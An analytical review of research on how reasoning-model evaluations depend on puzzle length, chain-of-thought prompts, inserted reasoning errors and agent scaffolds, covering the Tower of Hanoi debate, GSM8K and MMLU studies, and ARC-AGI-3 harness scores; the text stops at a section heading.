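In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first moves the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg, and afterwards moves them again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

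moves(N) = 2 · moves(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The number of moves grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps N red and N blue checkers along a line, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

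The Hanoi prompt gave the rules and an example with three disks, and required a complete list of moves, each with the disk's number, starting peg and destination. A simulator then carried out the moves. It accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, but marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

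### The reported collapse

On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and all the models scored zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Around the same point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

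Shojaee and colleagues also tried one prompt change, adding pseudocode for solving the puzzle. The models still failed at about the same sizes on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping, so the researchers concluded that the models couldn't reliably follow a procedure even when given one. This is a reasonable reading for the Tower of Hanoi, since the pseudocode gives the complete procedure. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks. A model that followed it would still have to find the solution, so that result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

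The number of moves predicted failure only among puzzles of the same type. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing is rarer in the training data, and they advise against using the number of moves to compare different types of puzzles.

### A program instead of a list

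In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a Lua function that prints the solution. He reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000.

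The comment also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but an obvious next move at every step, while Blocks World has a short solution but many possible moves. The models also scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, since six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three.

Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than any working sequence, although the simulator accepted both. The revised Apple paper prints that prompt without the word "minimum". It also leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks.

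The comment spread widely and then drew criticism. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an error-ridden joke. According to The Decoder, Lawsen himself described it as a joke, not a genuine rebuttal. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen wrote that he had meant it as obvious satire and was surprised that people took it for serious research.

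One of the errors affected the main argument. An earlier version assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning. Token use would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token budget would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Lawsen later corrected this. At his figure of 10 tokens per move, the final list needs 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12. Running out of tokens therefore can't explain failure at eight disks.

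In the corrected version, Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped to avoid making its answer too long. Some replies probably failed this way, though Shojaee and colleagues may have removed some of these when they discarded replies that didn't follow the requested format. But stopping early doesn't explain the many illegal moves that the simulator found partway through lists.

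The objection to River Crossing is correct whatever Lawsen's intentions were. The Lua result is much weaker evidence because the comment gives no success rates, covers only one size, and states in a footnote that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

Even if the result holds up, asking for a program tests something different from asking for the moves. The same short function solves the puzzle for 3 disks or 15, so the number of disks hardly affects the length of the answer. The function is also a standard programming exercise that models have probably seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about letting models use tools. They argue that a program shows that a model knows the solution, whereas they wanted to know whether it could work through the steps. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can get the puzzle solved should allow the program.

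*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 44 kinds of generated problems, tested some models with and without tools. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano, so whether models can use tools also changes the gaps between them. *BeyondBench* limits the size of each puzzle to what fits in a model's output, so for models that can write 32,000 tokens, Tower of Hanoi stops at eight disks.

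### What a constant error rate predicts

Long lists are also fragile. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all L moves right is:

P(success) = pᴸ

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve seven disks 88% of the time (0.999¹²⁷), ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

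Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models failed well inside the context limit and early in the solution. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 to 50 out of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. This is good evidence that the models hadn't run out of space, but it isn't evidence against a constant error rate. A model that makes one error per 100 moves will make its first at around move 100 on average, whether the solution has 1,000 moves or a million.

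A better test is whether a single per-move accuracy can explain both the success rates and the positions of the first errors. The table compares two accuracies with the reported results. The second, 97.8%, gives a first error at around move 45 on average.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% | Success at 97.8% | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 50% | Near-perfect (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking) |
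| 7 | 127 | 88% | 6% | Over 50% at about 100 moves |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 0.3% | First error around move 40–50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0% | First error around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% | First error sometimes before move 50 |

Neither rate fits. At 99.9%, models would solve most eight-disk puzzles, and the first error in failed attempts would come at move 122 on average. At 97.8%, the predicted position of the first error with eight disks matches the results, but Claude would have failed half of the five-disk puzzles, which it almost always solved. To fit both the five-disk and eight-disk results, the error rate has to rise with puzzle size, from at most about 0.5% per move at seven disks to about 2% at eight.

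The estimate is rough, because the reported positions are approximate and don't all come from the same model. DeepSeek-R1's scores alone would fit a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which implies 99.3% accuracy per move and predicts a 3% success rate at nine disks, where its performance had collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues also stress that a model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. But under a constant error rate, the standard deviation of the first error's position is about equal to its mean, so a few such cases are weak evidence against a constant rate.

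Without random sampling, R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but not a steady error rate, because the most probable token can still be wrong.

If the error rate does rise, it may be because the models stop working out the moves. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list. That would fit the drop in reasoning tokens near the point of collapse.

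### Shorter requests and solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether shorter answers would help. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks, ten times at each size, and was asked for only a fixed number of moves per request. Each new request started from the position the last one had reached. Success still fell as disks were added, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks.

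A second version had two copies of the model take turns. It did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length can't be the whole explanation. That is probably right, but their comparison is incomplete. They don't report results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original single request, and they compare its results on shorter requests with Claude and DeepSeek curves estimated from Apple's plots. If Gemini would have failed at six disks with a single request, then the shorter requests helped.

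Shorter requests also leave the total number of moves unchanged, so a constant error rate per move would make an error somewhere in the solution just as likely. They may make the task harder too, because a model that starts from the middle has to work out the next move from the position of the disks rather than continuing a pattern, as it can in one long list.

The River Crossing results changed much more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved them with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. A solution with 100 pairs takes about 200 crossings, but these can follow a very simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, until everyone is over. This never breaks the rules, because every actor stays with their own agent. The result shows that the model can write about 200 correct steps in a row when the pattern is easy,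 which is only slightly fewer than Tower of Hanoi needs with eight disks.

The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, so the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty unless the evaluator also considers the boat's capacity. The peak at five pairs is still unexplained. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute it to larger groups in the same boat having more possible solutions, but by their own rule those groups have none.

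Removing the impossible puzzles can't explain all of the improvement either. Shojaee and colleagues point out that their models mostly failed starting at three pairs with a two-person boat, a puzzle that is solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any of the puzzles that used a two-person boat. The prompts were nearly the same, so the change of model is the most likely cause.

### Nine puzzles and newer models

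In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (making a set of logical conditions true). They tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, and kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Apple study.

Success fell with difficulty on almost every puzzle, with the steepest average drop between the third and fourth levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. The text describes the levels by the kind of reasoning they require rather than the number of disks, so it doesn't show whether the newer models solved puzzles with more than eight disks.

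All the models did worse as the puzzles got harder, but they failed at different levels, and their ranking depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, answering about 80% correctly, and got furthest on satisfiability and Checker Jumping, but it failed the fourth Hanoi level. DeepSeek V3.2 passed that level and was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed at early levels of several other puzzles.

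Utsho and colleagues used the same prompt template for all levels of each puzzle, so that only the difficulty would change. They list this as a limitation because the point of collapse may depend on the prompting strategy.

The Sudoku results suggest the output format mattered. Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved even the easiest level, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the strongest models on the other puzzles, failed at every level. The prompt asked for the finished grid as a string of 81 characters, and any deviation from this format counted as a failure. Some models may have solved the puzzle but written the string incorrectly.

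The shape of the curve on the Tower of Hanoi can't show whether a model is reasoning or pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and took an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula pᴸ for the puzzle and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a model that follows the right method with occasional slips would fail just as abruptly.

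GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have both had successors since, and these results don't show where the newer models would fail.

### How much of the gradient came from the instruction

| Instruction | Models | Result on the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| List every move | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Failures begin at 7 or 8 disks |
| List every move, with the algorithm supplied | Reasoning models in the Apple study | Failures begin at about the same size |
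| Give a few moves per request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consistent failure from about 8 disks |
| Write a program | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 | Very high accuracy at 15 disks, few trials |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers the most direct comparison because it is the only model that both Lawsen and Shojaee et al. tested. It failed at around eight disks when it had to list the moves but apparently succeeded at 15 when it could write a program. The number of disks therefore matters a great deal under the first instruction and very little under the second, which is a slope change.

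The success rates give a rough idea of how much of the collapse came from the length of the list. Suppose a model solves seven disks half the time and keeps the same accuracy per move on larger puzzles. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the model would solve eight disks 25% of the time, nine disks 6% and ten disks 0.4%. The longer list alone would therefore bring the success rate close to zero by ten disks. The higher error rate per move on larger puzzles makes the collapse come perhaps one or two disks sooner.

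That smaller part of the gradient remains after accounting for the length of the list. It persisted when the prompt supplied the algorithm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with short requests suggest that it isn't unique to Claude. Evaluators could measure it directly by reporting the error rate per move at each puzzle size alongside the share of complete solutions.

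## Chain-of-thought prompts, and one gradient tested on three models

In the Tower of Hanoi tests, having to write out every step was part of what made the puzzle hard, but on many other tasks evaluators ask for written steps because they help. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately has to do all the intermediate work internally. A model that writes a chain of thought can store each intermediate result in the text and read it back later, which helps much more on a question with eight steps than on a question with one.

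Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time when it answers directly and 97% of the time when it writes the steps out, and its errors are independent:

| Steps | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 41% | 89% |
| 8 | 17% | 78% |

Written reasoning adds 17 points at one step and over 60 at eight, which flattens the gradient. This holds in log-odds too, where the gap between one step and eight shrinks from 2.99 to 2.19. But the benefit doesn't keep growing with more steps, and at 100 even the model that writes everything down succeeds only about 5% of the time.

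### Model size and the Inverse Scaling tasks

In 2022, early chain-of-thought prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. Later that year, researchers found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" often helped without examples. The technique works only in models above a certain size, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that size is getting smaller.

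Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, showed that such a prompt can change a whole trend. Their trend is over model size instead of difficulty, but it can change in the same ways. They tested Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. With the contest's own prompts, performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six it was U-shaped, falling and then rising, and on one it rose throughout.

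Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. On Negation QA, for example, a medium-sized model can answer the question as if the word "not" weren't there, which gives the wrong answer. A small model can't do either task and guesses, while a large one takes the negation into account.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models one worked example, with or without its reasoning. These are the accuracies, in percent, on four of the ten tasks they tested this way:

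| Task | Reasoning in the example | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | No | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| Negation QA | Yes | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful information) | No | 52.2 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 47.5 |
| Into the Unknown | Yes | 47.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 83.4 |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | No | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 72.8 |
| Sig Figs | Yes | 31.6 | 37.2 | 14.2 | 32.5 |
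| Resisting Correction (repeating text exactly) | No | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Resisting Correction | Yes | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |

On Negation QA, the 8B model outscored the 62B model by 22 points without reasoning but trailed it by 17 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the largest model's scores on seven of the ten tasks, but lowered them by 40 points on Sig Figs and by 15 on a task with repetitive algebra.

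Some of the change in slope probably came from the scoring. Wei and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring for the prompts without reasoning. For prompts with reasoning, the model had to write its answer after a set phrase, and the software looked for an exact match. The smallest model's fall from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction looks like a failure to produce that format. Such failures lower the small models' scores and make the trend with size look more positive. They can't explain the larger models' gains on Negation QA, where the 62B model's score more than doubled.

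### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

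Their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. An equals sign in the reply means the model did a calculation, so this split depends partly on how the model answered.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why reasoning helped. A model first turned each problem into a plan, written as a Python program for mathematics or as formal statements for logic. It then either answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from the plan alone. Giving the plan to a program that could execute it usually worked better still. These findings fit the idea that text serves as storage for intermediate results.

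Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) complicate this explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Across 25 tasks, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 69%. When they instead adjusted the model's internal state once, just before it answered directly, accuracy reached 85% with a tenth as much text. However, they built the adjustment for each question from internal states already sorted by whether those states led to the right answer. The experiment shows that the model can reach the right answer with little text when given this help, but not that it could do so unaided.

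Most of this evidence compares types of task, so it bears only indirectly on difficulty within a type. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites more direct evidence from 2024 work, in which increasing the number of reasoning steps often improved accuracy, with a larger effect on difficult tasks.

### What the instruction adds to newer models

Many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared prompts on GSM8K for a general model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two with more training in mathematical reasoning. Accuracies are in percent:

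| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 67.3 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 81.4 | 86.1 | 90.9 |
| With eight worked examples | 79.8 | 73.0 | 86.4 |

The sentence added 14 points for Llama and about 2 each for Mathstral and Qwen. Mathstral and Qwen had less room to improve before reaching 100%, but that explains only part of the difference, since the gain in log-odds was 0.75 for Llama, 0.18 for Mathstral and 0.25 for Qwen. In the example that Pushkin and colleagues print, Mathstral worked through the problem without being told to, while Llama gave a wrong answer first and then tried to justify it.

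Adding worked examples to the prompt reversed the ranking of Mathstral and Llama. Mathstral led by 16.5 points when the prompt contained only the problem, and trailed by 6.8 when it also contained eight examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples interferes with a model that already has its own way of solving problems.

They also found a scoring problem. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the software looked for the answer format used in the example, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number.

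None of these three is a reasoning model. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advised users to avoid the phrase with its o-series reasoning models.

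The instruction can still matter a lot for a small non-reasoning model. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 Nano's average score over six tasks was 0.134 with direct prompts and 0.279 with chain-of-thought prompts. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times.

An evaluator also has to check that the model keeps following the instruction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. Models told to think step by step stopped doing so after a few turns, because they copied the format of their earlier answers. Leaving the earlier reasoning in the conversation fixed this. Without the fix, success could have fallen faster with the number of turns only because the model had stopped reasoning.

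### Inserting errors into the reasoning

All these studies measured whether written reasoning raises the score. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, and whether that changes with difficulty. Their test works like this:

1. The model answers a question correctly, with at least three written steps.
2. The researchers put an error into one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
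3. They delete everything after that step and have the model continue from there.
4. They compare the new answer with the correct one.

In one of their examples, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The model can then do one of three things:

- In silent bypass, it ignores the error and concludes that she has 8 apples.
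- In self-correction, it points out that the problem says 3 and recovers.
- In error propagation, it accepts the 12 and gives a wrong answer.

The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-bench Hard. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two, they used five kinds of verbal error, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. They measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so a task counts as hard if that model often fails it.

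### The gradient on Gemma

Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, produced 21,238 usable continuations. The error spread to the answer in 3.9% of them on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-bench Hard. Accuracy on the original questions fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% and then 57.9%. On GSM8K, Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps are mostly decorative on easy tasks and constrain the answer on hard ones.

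The three datasets differ in more than difficulty, including the kind of error, so Jia and Mu also tried verbal errors on GSM8K, where 6.5% spread, and numerical errors on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-bench Hard, where 64.5% spread. They report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the kind of error for 0.8%. These figures overstate how cleanly they separated the two, because "difficulty" in that analysis is a ranking of datasets and so includes everything else that differs between them. The kind of error also mattered a great deal on the arithmetic task, where only 18.6% of verbal errors spread.

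The comparison within MMLU is more convincing because every subject has the same format and the same kinds of error. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to over 50% in the hardest subjects. Across the 16 subjects for which the paper lists both accuracy and propagation, their rank correlation is −0.96.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this gradient. Gemma answered 36% of college mathematics questions correctly. If it either knew the answer or guessed among four options, more than half of its correct answers were guesses, compared with about 2% in high-school psychology. A model that guessed is less likely to return to its original answer after any disturbance. However, Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted text, which suggests that the errors had some influence. A control that replaced the step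 with a harmless rewording would show how much influence they had.

Two annotators also checked the labels by independently reading 500 continuations, and they agreed every time on whether an error had spread. However, they reclassified 40% of the sampled propagation cases from BIG-bench Hard as silent bypass, because the software had failed to recognise correct answers. In a random sample of 60 continuations, the annotators' propagation rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-bench Hard. The gradient is still there, but faulty scoring made it look steeper.

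### Llama and a distilled DeepSeek model

Jia and Mu repeated the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions, followed by the share of errors that spread:

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
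| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

On Llama, more errors spread on every dataset, and the datasets stayed in the same order. The gap between GSM8K and BIG-bench Hard was 53 points for Llama and 37 for Gemma, but the gaps were similar in log-odds, at 2.6 and 2.8. On that scale, Llama's results look more like an overall increase than a change in slope.

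However, a model's own accuracy doesn't determine how often errors spread. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-bench Hard had nearly the same accuracy, yet 12.4% of errors spread in one case and 40.9% in the other. The order of the datasets carried over from Gemma to Llama, but no single curve linked accuracy to how often errors spread.

The accuracy figures also depend on the set-up. Pushkin and colleagues measured 67.3% to 81.4% for the same Llama model on GSM8K without worked examples, well above the 55.3% here. The distilled model's 38.5% is even further below its published result of about 85%. Jia and Mu tried three prompt formats, which all gave 38% to 44%, and attribute the gap to always choosing the most probable token.

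On the distilled model, fewer errors propagated and the gradient was smaller on both scales, with a gap of 12 points, or 1.3 in log-odds, between GSM8K and BIG-bench Hard. Jia and Mu say that propagation on this model is not monotonic in accuracy, but in their own figures it rises from 2.7% to 5.1% to 16.8% as accuracy falls from 52.4% to 38.5% to 20.2%. Propagation is out of order with difficulty only if GSM8K is really the easiest of the three benchmarks for this model, as its published score suggests.

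### Self-checking and other explanations

Jia and Mu think the compression comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers and may teach it to check its own work. As evidence, they report that the distilled model corrected 46.0% of errors on MMLU and 42.3% on BIG-bench Hard, compared with 36.3% and 21.7% for Gemma.

The self-correction rate is their least reliable measurement. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku, decided whether a continuation had ignored an error (silent bypass) or corrected it. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions on 15,336 Gemma continuations with correct answers, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The annotators read 86 of 119 supposed self-corrections as bypass. Error propagation doesn't have this problem because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong. The finding that fewer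 errors spread in the distilled model is therefore fairly reliable, but self-checking is a much less certain explanation for it.

The test also differed. The distilled model writes a long block of thinking before a shorter solution, and Jia and Mu put errors only into the solution. If the thinking stayed in the context, the model could copy the correct result from it. Gemma and Llama had no such block. The distilled model also contributed only 1,603 continuations, all from solutions with at least four steps.

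Training might also make a model rely less on its written reasoning in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed models through chain-of-thought training in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* The actions the models chose without reasoning improved substantially, while the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same. Later versions were also less likely to change their action in response to their written reasoning. Such a model would pass on fewer inserted errors even if it never checked its reasoning.

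### Model family or training method

The gradient held in two instruction-tuned models from different developers and weakened in a model trained to reason. This suggests that the developer may matter less than post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to continue text. The GSM8K results from Pushkin and colleagues also suggest this. "Let's think step by step" raised scores by 2.3 points for both Mathstral and Qwen, which come from different developers but both had extra training in mathematics, and by far more for Llama.

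Both studies tested only three models, though, and the models differ in more than their post-training. Only the distilled model in Jia and Mu's study is built on Qwen, so its results could reflect Qwen's architecture or original training data. Jia and Mu also tried to compare Gemma with its base version, but the base model rarely wrote its reasoning in steps that they could alter. Their models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's large reasoning models.

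The same edit can test different things in different model families. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer into Llama's reasoning on GSM8K problems, the model wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated that as its final answer. Gemma usually kept going and got the right answer.

A better test of post-training would compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. To make the comparison fair, the researchers would also have to insert errors into the thinking block, where the R1-trained model does most of its reasoning.

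## Agent scaffolds: same model, same tasks, different scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two very different scores for one model on one set of games. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. (The score compares the player's number of actions with the number that people needed, so it isn't simply the share of games the model solved.)

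The two scaffolds differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness carries over notes that the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Astra's scores, in percent, also depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize asked for:

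| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. When both harnesses used the same setting, the gap between them was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter, so a researcher's conclusion about the value of extra reasoning would have depended on which harness they used.

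ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models from different developers through the same minimal interface, where each model has to decide for itself what to write down. It uses the 99.9% score to show how well Astra does with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports compared scores from different harnesses. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Even the comparison between 7.8% and 62.7% may not be exact, because OpenAI's July description of that harness differs somewhat from ARC Prize's September description.

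### What a scaffold does at each step

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list the choices that a scaffold makes while a model works on a task. Put in order, they form a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles the text that the model will read: the task, the list of available tools and some record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes a reply, and the scaffold interprets it as a tool call, a final answer or an invalid message.
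3. The scaffold runs the tool. If the tool fails, the scaffold either tries again or passes the error to the model.
4. It adds the result to the record and shortens the record if it has become too long.
5. It either stops or goes back to the beginning.

The fourth step caused much of the trouble on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including what Sol had observed early in the game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the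 output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and doesn't report the effect of each setting separately, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its finding.

Small differences in a scaffold's tools can affect scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds on software repairs. One of them, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and kills any command after 30 seconds, so a slow test suite has to run in the background. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. However, they gave the models a different version of the program Node from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, a model rebuilt a component with that version, which crashed the grader, and the attempt counted as a failure.

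When a scaffold automatically retries failed requests, the score can stop depending on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model collects records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page and removed duplicates. With it, all seven models submitted identical data and scored 1.000 against the true records. When the models had to do this work themselves, GPT-5 and three Claude models still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. Each score is an average of only five runs, but the change is far too large to be noise.

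The stopping rule determines how long a model has to recover from a mistake. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. All three scaffolds had a 15-minute time limit, but Goose and OpenHands-SDK also stopped after 40 turns, so a model that needed more turns could succeed only with OpenCode. The extra turns helped little, because most of the OpenCode runs that used them failed.

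A generous limit makes this problem small. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs language models, allowed 350 steps or 210 minutes per attempt. Only 42 of 1,749 attempts (2.4%) failed because they reached a limit, so removing the limits would have raised the average score by at most 2.4 points. A token budget can also cut off an attempt that would have succeeded.

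### Large effects

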